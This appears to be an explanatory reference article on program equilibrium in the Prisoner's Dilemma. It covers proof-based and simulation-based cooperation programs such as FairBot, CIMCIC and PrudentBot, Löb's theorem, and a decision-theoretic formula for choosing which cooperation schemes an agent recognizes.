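# Choosing Which Cooperation Schemes an Agent Should Recognize

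## What does it mean for a program to recognize a cooperation scheme?

A cooperation scheme is a method a program uses to decide, from another program's source code, whether to cooperate with it. These schemes apply when two programs act for different owners and each can read the other's code before it acts. Both owners would gain if both programs cooperated, but each would gain more by receiving help and giving none. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have proposed several schemes since the 1980s. Some don't work with one another, so a developer has to decide which schemes an agent should recognize in other programs.

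### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists study this temptation through the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story about prison sentences.

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, put the choice in plain terms to Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*: raise your own payoff by 1, or raise the other player's by 3. Two cooperators therefore end with 3 each, and two defectors with 1 each. A player who defects on a cooperator collects both amounts, which makes 4, and the cooperator gets nothing. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust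 Program Equilibria*, uses the same payoffs (the first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating. Against a cooperator it gives 4 instead of 3, and against a defector 1 instead of 0. So two players who each maximize their own payoff both defect and get 1, though both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their choice alone.

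### Games between programs

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, took up an old argument for cooperating from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so they will either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each. It is hard to say what "the same" means for people. Howard replaced the people with programs, which can be identical in an exact sense, and let each program read the other's code.

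In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the source code of the other player's program and then outputs an action. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) distinguish the game between designers, whose moves are programs, from the Prisoner's Dilemma that those programs play.

Let p(q) be the action that program p outputs after reading program q. If one player submits p and the other submits q, the actions are p(q) and q(p), and the table gives the payoffs. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other's program stays the same. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the designers choose programs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term.

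Choosing programs instead of actions changes the incentives because the counterpart can read a player's code. If a player switches from cooperating to defecting, the counterpart's action may change too, which cannot happen in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma.

The model needs a rule for programs that never finish, since they never choose a move. Howard sets a time limit. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, and Rubinstein (1998), in *Computability Constraints in Games*, gives each player a default action that counts as the move if the machine does not stop. The model also makes the strong assumption of full read access. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that in most practical settings players see only part of one another, as when users can query a deployed AI model but cannot see its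 weights.

Mutual defection can still be an equilibrium when programs read each other's code, because if both players submit a program that always defects, neither gains by switching. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every pure equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium. Reading code also adds equilibria. Tennenholtz shows that any payoffs the players can reach with independent, possibly random actions occur in some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what the other could hold them down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. So one equilibrium gives each player 3, and in another the first player always cooperates, the second cooperates half the time, and they receive 1.5 and 3.5. Two designers who want to cooperate may therefore have to agree on the terms as well as on the code.

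### The exact-copy program

The simplest program that sustains cooperation goes like this:

```
if counterpart == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Researchers call this program CliqueBot or Cooperate with Copies, but "exact-copy program" describes it better. R. Preston McAfee introduced it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard discovered it independently and learned of McAfee's result only when his own paper was about to go to print. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later gave their own versions.

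Suppose the counterpart is an exact-copy program, E, which cooperates only with a program whose text is identical to its own. A player who also submits E gets 3. A player who submits anything else gets 1 for defecting or 0 for cooperating, because E defects. Deviating lowers the player's payoff by at least 2, so (E, E) is a program equilibrium with full cooperation. E also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because any program with the same text cooperates back. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this property being unexploitable.

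A program that compares another program with itself would seem to need a copy of its whole text inside that text, along with its other instructions. Howard solved this with quotation. His program is a block of instructions followed by the same block in quotation marks. The instructions check that the counterpart's code begins with the quoted text and that the rest is that text in quotation marks, so only a letter-for-letter copy passes. Howard's BASIC version takes 37 lines.

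A program can always decide whether to follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is like me" by comparing the two programs' texts. Rubinstein argues that the more natural rule, "cooperate if the other player cooperates," is not an algorithm. If both players follow it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, and the rule doesn't determine which occurs. Running the other program to see what it does doesn't help, because if the other program does the same, neither ever finishes.

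Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of the program and five programs that always defect, in which each plays every other once. With the payoffs above, each defector gets 1 against each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9. Each exact-copy program gets 3 against each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 17.

### How an extra space breaks it

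All of this depends on both players submitting the same text. Howard saw the difficulty at once. Insert a few spaces into one line of his program, adjust the quoted copy to match, and the result is a new program that works just as well among its own copies and defects against the original. Oesterheld gave Filan a second example, in which another author writes the rule the other way round:

```
if counterpart != this_program:
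    defect
else:
    cooperate
```

Any reader would say the two authors had the same idea, but their programs still defect on each other, so each author gets 1 when they could have gotten 3. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

Comparing behavior instead of text does not fix this. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, consider a program that cooperates if its counterpart would act as it does in every situation, and observe that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent in this sense. Even a perfect test would not get the two versions to cooperate because, as Filan remarks, they behave differently. One cooperates with the first text and defects against the second, and the other does the reverse.

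Howard's own, more practical fix is for each program to compare only its Prisoner's Dilemma subroutine with the other's. Two large programs could then cooperate if they shared that subroutine, even if they differed everywhere else. Their programmers would still have to agree on a text, but a shorter one. That may be easy where they can talk beforehand, or where one company runs many copies of one system. Oesterheld's worry is about programmers who work independently, perhaps years apart, on programs that do much more than play this game.

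Two main alternatives to comparing program texts base the decision on what the counterpart will do. A proof-based program, such as DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation", also known as FairBot), searches for a mathematical proof that the counterpart will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. A simulation-based program runs the counterpart to see how it acts. One example is the ε-grounded FairBot, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the counterpart and copies its action. The ε chance of cooperating without a simulation keeps such programs from simulating each other forever.

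### Acceptance has two sides

A recognizer is the part of an agent that tests whether a counterpart follows a given scheme. It may compare strings, search for proofs or run the counterpart, and an agent may have more than one. An agent's recognized set contains every scheme it accepts, meaning that it cooperates with programs that follow the scheme. An agent is narrow if this set is small and broad if it is large. The exact-copy program is about as narrow as a cooperative agent can be, because its set contains only one program text.

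Recognizing more schemes does not necessarily benefit an agent. Accepting a counterpart means cooperating with it, and with the counterpart's action held fixed, cooperating always lowers the agent's payoff by 1. Accepting is worthwhile only if the counterpart cooperates *because* the agent does, or because of something in the agent's code that goes along with cooperating. In that case, accepting raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 3. If the counterpart defects regardless, accepting lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, and if it cooperates regardless, from 4 to 3.

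Suppose a developer has heard that many others use the exact-copy program E and wants their agent, B, to support it. The developer stores E's text inside B and adds a line telling B to cooperate if its counterpart is E. When B meets E, B finds the match and cooperates, but E compares B's text with its own, finds that they differ, and defects. B's developer gets 0 and E's developer gets 4. Without the extra line, both programs would have defected and each developer would have gotten 1. Because E cooperates only with exact copies of itself, B's developer can get 3 from E only by submitting E itself and giving up everything else that B does.

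In *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Mikio Nakayama proves that both kinds of program exist. "Kin recognition players" cooperate if and only if the counterpart is kin to them, while other programs sacrifice themselves for the kin of some reference player. The kin recognizers are evolutionarily stable, which means that a small group of invaders with another program cannot spread among them. The self-sacrificing programs, which include B with its extra line, are not evolutionarily stable.

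Storing a counterpart's text can help, though, when the counterpart responds to actions. Howard imagines a program on a fast computer that can work out what any slower program will do against it, and then does the same. Someone writing a slow program who has a listing of the fast one can store it and add a line to cooperate when the counterpart's text matches. The fast program predicts this cooperation and cooperates too, so both sides get 3. The added line is the same as B's, but the other program's test is different because it tests the slow program's action.

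The two programs also don't have to resemble each other. Howard notes that a small change to his quotation trick yields programs P and Q that cooperate with each other, though neither cooperates with a copy of itself. Mutual acceptance requires each program's test to accept the other program.

This makes lists of approved programs awkward to maintain. Barasz and colleagues consider an exact-copy program extended with a list of other source codes that it will accept, and warn that the list should include only codes that would cooperate with the *extended* version. The original exact-copy program would not. Each new entry also changes the agent's own source code, so any counterpart that recognizes the agent only by its old code will reject it. A developer who adds entries can therefore lose existing partners, unless those partners test the agent's behavior or check only a part of the code that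 the update did not change.

### Choosing before the counterparts are known

Program equilibrium describes a pair of programs that are each a best response to the other. It doesn't help a developer choose a program when the other one is unknown, as it usually is for agents that deal with strangers. Some settings reduce this problem by allowing revisions. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote the competing programs over ten rounds, and before each new round a model could read the code its opponent had submitted in the last one. But the opponent could rewrite its program at the same time, so a model might face different code from what it had read.

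No single program does best against every opponent. Howard suspected that this might be so, and the exact-copy program E shows that it is. Let E′ be E with one extra space and the quoted copy adjusted to match. Against E, only E earns 3, and every other program earns at most 1. Against E′, only E′ earns 3. A developer who expects to meet E seven times out of ten should submit E rather than E′, and one who expects to meet E′ that often should submit E′. Both have to commit to a program text before the first meeting.

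## Which schemes already cooperate with each other without separate support?

A developer who expects to meet both E and E′ has to choose between them, because each tests the counterpart's text. The developer can avoid that choice by using a program that tests what the counterpart will do. Researchers proposed four such programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma between 2014 and 2022, and any two of them cooperate under conditions that a developer can check. An agent that uses one of the four therefore needs no extra code to cooperate with the other three. Some other designs are not part of this group, including one with a more generous-sounding name than any of the four.

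### Four programs that test behavior

Vladimir Slepnev came up with DUPOC in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published it as FairBot:

```
if provable("counterpart(this_program) = cooperate"):
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Here "provable" means that the statement follows from Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Any program's text can be encoded as a number, so statements about a program's output can be written as statements about numbers. No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch and colleagues use a version, DUPOC(k), that checks every string of up to k characters and defects if none is a valid proof that its counterpart cooperates. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a counterpart that defects against it.

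Critch and colleagues also introduced CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), which looks for a proof of a weaker statement:

```
if provable("if this_program(counterpart) = cooperate,
             then counterpart(this_program) = cooperate"):
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

To cooperate, DUPOC has to prove that its counterpart cooperates, while CIMCIC only has to prove that its counterpart cooperates if CIMCIC does. Defectors can't exploit CIMCIC either, because it cooperates only when it has proved this conditional, which then implies that its counterpart cooperates too.

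PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed, is DUPOC with a second test. The counterpart must also defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects, and this keeps PrudentBot from cooperating with programs that would cooperate with anyone. Oesterheld added a threshold θ to the second test, because some counterparts choose their action partly at random:

```
if provable("counterpart(this_program) = cooperate")
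   and provable+("counterpart defects against DefectBot
                  with probability at least θ"):
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The plus sign marks a slightly stronger set of axioms, Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that it is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Without this assumption, PrudentBot would reject DUPOC. DUPOC defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so showing that DUPOC's search fails requires assuming that the axioms are consistent.

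The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't look for proofs at all:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run counterpart(this_program) and copy its action
```

When two of these programs meet, they run each other in turn until one cooperates without running the other. The program that ran it copies that move, and so does each earlier program in the chain, back to the first.

### Löb's theorem

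Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, provided their proof searches are long enough. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. When Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P," they also prove P itself. So they prove "if P is provable, then P" only for statements that they prove anyway, even though we believe that they prove only truths.

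Critch and colleagues retell the logician Raymond Smullyan's example of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. If the patient can work out that believing in the cure would make it work, then by Löb's theorem the patient will believe in it, and so it will work.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P," and suppose S is provable. The axioms then prove both S and that S is provable, and together these imply P. So P is provable, and by the theorem's assumption P is true. This argument proves that if S is provable, then P, which is S itself. So S is provable, and P follows.

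Oesterheld uses the theorem to show that DUPOC and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, although DUPOC searches for proofs and the ε-grounded FairBot runs code.

1. If P is provable, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, because that is what its code does.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, which either cooperates outright or runs DUPOC and copies its action.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give "if P is provable, then P." Both steps follow directly from the two programs' code, so the axioms can prove this.
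4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P.
5. DUPOC therefore finds a proof of P and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too.

The argument uses one fact about what each program does, so it never has to follow an endless chain in which each program reasons about the other's reasoning. How the code is written therefore hardly matters. Barasz and colleagues point out that two DUPOCs cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, as long as both sets contain a common core strong enough for the argument. E and E′, by contrast, fail to cooperate because their code differs by a single space.

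### Any two of the four cooperate

Oesterheld's main theorem shows that if ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and θ is at most 1 − ε, then any two of the four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium. Critch and colleagues had already proved that DUPOC and CIMCIC cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues had proved the same for DUPOC and PrudentBot.

CIMCIC passes PrudentBot's second test because it provably defects against DefectBot under the stronger axioms. Each of the two programs then cooperates once it has a proof that the other does, so Löb's theorem applies as before. The proof that CIMCIC and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate doesn't need the theorem, because CIMCIC looks for a proof that its counterpart cooperates if CIMCIC does, and this follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code.

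The limit of 2/3 on ε comes from the payoffs. A program that always defects against the ε-grounded FairBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3ε. A program that cooperates gets 3, so defecting gives a higher payoff only when ε is above 2/3. When ε is 0.05, defecting averages 1.15. The other three programs cooperate only with cooperators, so a defector gets 1 from them. Cooperating is therefore the best reply to each of the four, so every pair is an equilibrium.

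The theorem is about two-player games. In a three-player game, each ε-grounded FairBot would have to simulate the other two players. Cooper and colleagues calculate that each simulation would then start 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so with a small ε the simulations would multiply instead of dying out. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. But a developer can't assume that programs with this new design will cooperate with the four programs above.

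### Two mismatches

The exact-copy program defects against every program whose text differs from its own, so it cooperates with none of the four. DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot find no proof that it will cooperate, so they defect too, and both owners get 1. The ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates with probability ε, so its owner gets 1 − ε on average and the exact-copy program's owner gets 1 + 3ε.

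PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot can also miss each other, because of a single number. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot with probability ε, so it defects against it with probability 1 − ε. If θ is higher than that, PrudentBot's second test fails and PrudentBot defects. (The wording of Oesterheld's Proposition 10 also puts the case θ = 1 − ε among the failures, but its proof and his main theorem both count it as cooperation.)

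Suppose one developer runs an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 and another runs PrudentBot with θ = 0.99. PrudentBot's owner then averages 1.15 and FairBot's owner 0.95. With θ = 0.9, both would have gotten 3. The original PrudentBot requires proof that the counterpart defects against DefectBot, which amounts to θ = 1, so it never cooperates with an ε-grounded FairBot.

A developer can avoid this by lowering θ, which makes the second test laxer, or by lowering ε, which makes the simulations longer. The developers can't tell from the names "PrudentBot" and "ε-grounded FairBot" whether their programs will cooperate.

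### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues also studied a program that reverses DUPOC's default. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") gives its counterpart the benefit of the doubt:

```
if provable("counterpart(this_program) = defect"):
    defect
else:
    cooperate
```

Two CUPODs, which cooperate unless they find a proof that the other defects, defect against each other when their search is long enough. This happens even though CUPOD looks more cooperative than DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and many readers of the paper expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily. If there is a proof that two CUPODs defect, they find it and defect. So "if it is provable that they defect, then they defect" is itself provable, and by Löb's theorem a proof that they defect exists. The same argument leads two DUPOCs to cooperate, because they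 search for a proof of cooperation.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but the problem stayed open for four years. They saw that the natural argument for this has a gap. The argument is that the two programs are mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so they must take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it would have to be the one that defects. But exchanging the two words in the programs does not exchange them in the proof checker that both programs use, so a short proof that a program cooperates might have no equally short counterpart about defecting.

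In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It has one symbol for "cooperate" and one for "defect," and its axioms state that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. They also had to name programs inside proofs so that the swap turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's.

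Suppose DUPOC finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. Exchanging the labels gives an equally long proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD. CUPOD searches for exactly this proof with the same limit, so it finds the proof and defects. DUPOC has then proved a false statement, which is impossible if the axioms prove only truths, so DUPOC's search must fail. CUPOD's search also fails, because exchanging the labels in a proof for CUPOD would give one for DUPOC. Both programs fall back on their defaults, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC's owner gets 4 and CUPOD's owner gets 0.

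This holds for every length limit that both programs share. Duclaux and colleagues checked it in Lean, a programming language that verifies each step of a proof mechanically. The theorem applies to their proof system, and a developer whose proof checker treats the two labels differently can't rely on it.

The same work shows how unreliable intuition is about these programs. Critch and colleagues had also described DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the counterpart's defection, and stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a long enough search, DIMCID defects against every program. If DIMCID finds its proof, it defects, so the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the counterpart defects" is true simply because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's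 theorem it is provable, whatever the counterpart does.

### What limits on proof length leave open

Oesterheld's theorem allows proofs of any length, but real programs have to limit how long a proof they search for. DUPOC still cooperates with itself and with CIMCIC if the limit is high enough. The proofs of these results show that such a limit exists without computing it, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit one as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a developer can't calculate in advance whether a given limit is enough for two DUPOCs to cooperate.

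PrudentBot has a deeper problem because its second test requires a proof that the counterpart defects against DefectBot. A DUPOC defects there because its own proof search fails, so PrudentBot has to prove that the search failed. Without a limit on proof length, the stronger axioms make this possible. Duclaux and colleagues point out that with a limit, no stronger system solves the problem, and PrudentBot can only search longer.

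They also show that a proof that a search failed can be longer than the search's length limit. Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects, and otherwise defects. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so the search fails and the program defects. It is therefore true that the program defects, but no proof of this has k characters or fewer.

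How much longer such proofs have to be depends on an unsolved question in logic, the length of the shortest proof that the axioms yield no contradiction within n characters. Logicians know that this length is at least some fixed power of n, but not whether a length of about n is enough. As a result, when PrudentBot has a length limit, Duclaux and colleagues can't say whether it and its opponent both cooperate or both defect when the opponent is DUPOC, CIMCIC or another PrudentBot with the same limit. CUPOD against CIMCIC is also open, with three possible outcomes. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main comparison, which doesn't include PrudentBot. The other nine depend on questions of this kind.

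Oesterheld noted that the details of the proof search matter more for PrudentBot than for the others. DUPOC and CIMCIC are therefore safer choices for a program that has to run on a real computer.

### Count groups of designs, not names

Suppose a developer expects 20% of counterparts to be E, 20% to be E′, and 15% to be each of DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot. Each of the last four cooperates with 60% of counterparts (if ε and θ fit and the proof searches succeed), while E and E′ each cooperate with only 20%, despite being the most common individual designs. The prior should therefore assign probabilities to groups of designs in which every pair cooperates, with each group's probability equal to the sum of its members' shares.

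The table shows what a developer who submits DUPOC gets from each design without additional code. The limits on proof length, where they apply, are equal and high enough.

| Counterpart | DUPOC | Counterpart's action | Payoffs (DUPOC's owner first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC or CIMCIC | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot, unlimited proofs | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
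| PrudentBot, limited proofs | Open | Same as DUPOC | 3, 3 or 1, 1 |
| Exact-copy program | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| CUPOD | Defects | Cooperates | 4, 0 |

A separate recognizer for CIMCIC or the ε-grounded FairBot would be more code for the developer to write, run and keep secure, and the agent would cooperate with the same counterparts as before, since those rows already show 3, 3. A recognizer that made the agent cooperate with CUPOD would lower the payoff of the agent's owner from 4 to 3. Only the exact-copy row could be improved, but as the last section showed, an added line can't improve it.

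Two schemes that each cooperate with a third may not cooperate with each other, so every pair in a group needs checking. Duclaux and colleagues include a program called TitForTatBot, which runs its counterpart against a program that always cooperates, then copies the counterpart's move. DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so TitForTatBot cooperates with DUPOC, and DUPOC can prove this and cooperates back. PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC but defects against a program that always cooperates, so it and TitForTatBot defect against each other. A developer who expects many TitForTatBots should therefore prefer DUPOC to PrudentBot.

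Two compatible designs can also differ in which other agents they can cooperate with. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If it finds no proof, DUPOC defects even against a network that would have cooperated, while an ε-grounded FairBot can run the network and copy its action. Adding a simulation test could therefore let a proof-based agent cooperate with cooperative counterparts whose code is too opaque for a proof.

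## How can the choice be written as a calculation?

Whether such a simulation test is worth adding depends on how many opaque counterparts the agent will meet and how many resources the test uses. A developer can combine both with the risks in one formula and compare sets of recognized schemes by their average payoff. The model below is original to this reference and doesn't come from the literature on program games, though its parts are all standard decision theory.

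### The value of a recognized set

Let K be an agent's recognized set, and suppose for now that every counterpart the agent rejects also defects. With the payoffs used so far, the agent's owner then gets 3 if both programs cooperate, 0 if only the agent does, and 1 if both defect.

M(K) is the share of counterparts with which both programs cooperate, and Q(K) is the share that the agent falsely accepts. The remaining share, 1 − M − Q, ends in mutual defection. The average payoff is therefore 3·M + 0·Q + 1·(1 − M − Q), which simplifies to 1 + 2·M − Q.

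Two costs come off this. C(K) is the inspection cost per meeting, in the same units as the payoffs. A(K) is the chance per meeting that a counterpart breaks the agent through its testing code, multiplied by the loss when that happens. The value of the set is then:

```
V(K) = 1 + 2·M(K) − 1·Q(K) − C(K) − A(K)
```

An agent that accepts nobody and tests nobody gets 1. Each partner it wins adds 2, and each defector it wrongly accepts costs 1.

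Q and A both come from hostile counterparts, but the losses differ in size. If a program passes a test and then defects, the owner loses one unit in one game. A program that exploits a bug in the testing code might take over the agent and any accounts or data it controls. If such an attack loses the owner 100 units and happens once in 1,000 meetings, A is 0.001 × 100 = 0.10.

The weights 2 and 1 depend on the payoffs. The weight on M is the payoff for mutual cooperation minus the payoff for mutual defection, and the weight on Q is the payoff for mutual defection minus the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Duclaux and colleagues use 2, 0 and −1 for these three payoffs, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use 3, 1 and 0. Both sets of payoffs give weights of 2 and 1.

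M and Q also depend on the developer's prior. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) formalize this kind of decision in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each player has a probability distribution over the programs that the other might submit, and submits the program with the highest expected payoff under that distribution. When both do so, they are in a subjective equilibrium, even if their distributions are wrong.

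They illustrate the danger with two owners whose AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and if the assistants pick different slots, both owners get 0. Each owner expects the other's assistant to give way to a program that always insists on one slot, so each submits a program that insists on its owner's favorite. Both get 0, even though each made the best choice given what they believed. The formula can mislead a developer in the same way, because it takes the prior as given.

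### Who belongs in M and who in Q

A counterpart belongs in M only if each program accepts the other, so a developer can't estimate M by counting the programs that pass the agent's tests. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes NiceProbeInspector, a program whose test makes errors in both directions. It takes the counterpart's code, replaces every call that runs NiceProbeInspector itself with the answer "cooperate," and cooperates if the edited code can no longer defect. This avoids long chains of simulations, but the program defects against its own copy. The copy contains no such call, so the edit changes nothing and the analysis can't determine what the copy will do.

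NiceProbeInspector accepts BudgetBot, which runs its counterpart for up to a second and copies its action, or defects if the time runs out. The time limit looks harmless in the edited code, which has nothing slow left in it. But in the real match, running NiceProbeInspector may take longer than a second, and then BudgetBot defects. BudgetBot belongs in Q because the agent's owner gets 0, even though BudgetBot isn't hostile.

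DUPOC's Q is 0 as long as it can read all of the counterpart's code. Duclaux and colleagues also study a version that receives only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. This version searches for a proof that each program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if the programs with such a proof have a total probability of at least a threshold α. Defectors can exploit it, since the program it actually faces may not be one it has proved will cooperate.

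The payoffs can be used to set such a threshold. Suppose an agent can accept or reject a group of similar-looking counterparts as a whole, and a fraction p of them will cooperate. Accepting the group changes the average payoff per member by 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/3. Leaving costs aside, accepting a group is therefore worthwhile if more than a third of its members will cooperate, even if most will defect.

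Medical statisticians use the same reasoning to judge diagnostic tests. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) score a test by its net benefit, which is the share of true positives minus a weighted share of false positives. They set the weight using the lowest risk at which a patient would agree to treatment. A man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are 1 to 4. At a threshold of 1/3 the odds are 1 to 2, and net benefit becomes M − Q/2, which is half of 2·M − Q.

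The idea is much older than program games. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, credits the original formula to the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce. The formula multiplies the true positives by a profit, subtracts the false positives times a loss, and divides the result by the number of cases. With a profit of 2 and a loss of 1, this is 2·M − Q.

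### The rule for one more scheme

Suppose an agent already has the set K and its developer is considering a further scheme. Write ΔM for the resulting increase in M, and likewise for the other terms. The average payoff changes by 2·ΔM − ΔQ − ΔC − ΔA, so the developer should add the scheme only if:

```
2·ΔM > ΔQ + ΔC + ΔA
```

In words, twice the newly reached share has to exceed the added false acceptance, inspection cost and attack cost. Because only the newly reached share counts toward the gain, a CIMCIC recognizer has a ΔM of 0 for a DUPOC agent, however common CIMCIC is.

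A test that adds no new cooperation partners can still be worth including if it makes ΔC negative. Filan sketched an agent that first checks whether the counterpart's code equals its own, then whether it equals a standard ε-grounded FairBot, and otherwise behaves as an ε-grounded FairBot itself. The last step would cooperate with those counterparts anyway, so the two text comparisons don't change M. Their only possible benefit is to save the agent a chain of simulations. Filan doubted that they would help much, because an extra space in the counterpart's code makes both comparisons fail.

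### A worked example

Suppose a developer expects these counterparts:

| Counterpart | Share |
|---|---|
| Proof-based programs (DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot) | 35% |
| ε-grounded FairBots | 20% |
| Users of certificate scheme A | 20% |
| Users of certificate scheme B | 5% |
| Exact-copy programs | 5% |
| Hostile programs | 15% |

A certificate here is a file that an auditor signs after checking that a program cooperates with every other holder of the same certificate. Holders defect against everyone else. An agent that supports a scheme also carries that scheme's certificate, so acceptance is mutual. The hostile programs always defect, and some have forged certificates. The shares and costs are made up for illustration.

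The calculation can start with a proof test, which reduces the value by 0.10 per meeting. Oesterheld showed that proof-based programs and ε-grounded FairBots cooperate with one another if ε and θ are suitable, so this test covers 35% + 20% = 55% of counterparts and accepts no defectors. The value is 1 + 2 × 0.55 − 0.10 = 2.00.

A separate simulation test would reach the same 55%, so ΔM is 0 and adding the test would be a loss at any cost above 0. But if 5% of the population were networks too opaque for a proof, and these networks cooperated with cooperators, the simulation test would be worth adding at any total cost below 0.10.

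Scheme A reaches another 20%, which is worth 0.40. Forgers make up 5% of all counterparts, so ΔQ is 0.05. Inspection lowers the payoff by 0.02, and the attack risk is 0.001 × 100 = 0.10. These three losses total 0.17, so the scheme adds 0.40 − 0.17 = 0.23 and raises the average payoff to 2.23.

Scheme B reaches 5%, which is worth 0.10. It has fewer forgers, at 2% of counterparts, and the same inspection cost and attack risk as A. Its costs come to 0.14, so it nets −0.04. The table compares the possible choices:

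| The agent accepts | M | Q | C + A | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Everybody, without testing | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.65 |
| Only exact copies of a known program | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Programs that pass the proof test | 0.55 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Proof test and B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.96 |
| Proof test and A | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 2.23 |
| Proof test, A and B | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 2.19 |

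The table includes an "everybody" row because Vickers and colleagues compare every medical test with treating all patients and with treating none. Here, cooperating with everybody beats defecting against everybody, and the proof test's gain of 0.10 comes from avoiding 0.45 of false acceptance. The value of 1.65 assumes that none of the proof-based programs are PrudentBots, which would defect here. If all of them were, the row's value would fall to 0.60.

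The exact-copy row gives the value of submitting that program itself, which is the only way to win its 5% of counterparts.

### What decides whether B pays

Recognizing B subtracts 0.14 from the agent's expected payoff and adds 2 times the share of counterparts that use B, so it is worthwhile when that share is above 7%. A developer who is unsure of the share needs only its average, because the formula is linear in the shares. If B's share is equally likely to be 2% or 12%, the average is 7%, and the developer should be indifferent between recognizing B and leaving it out.

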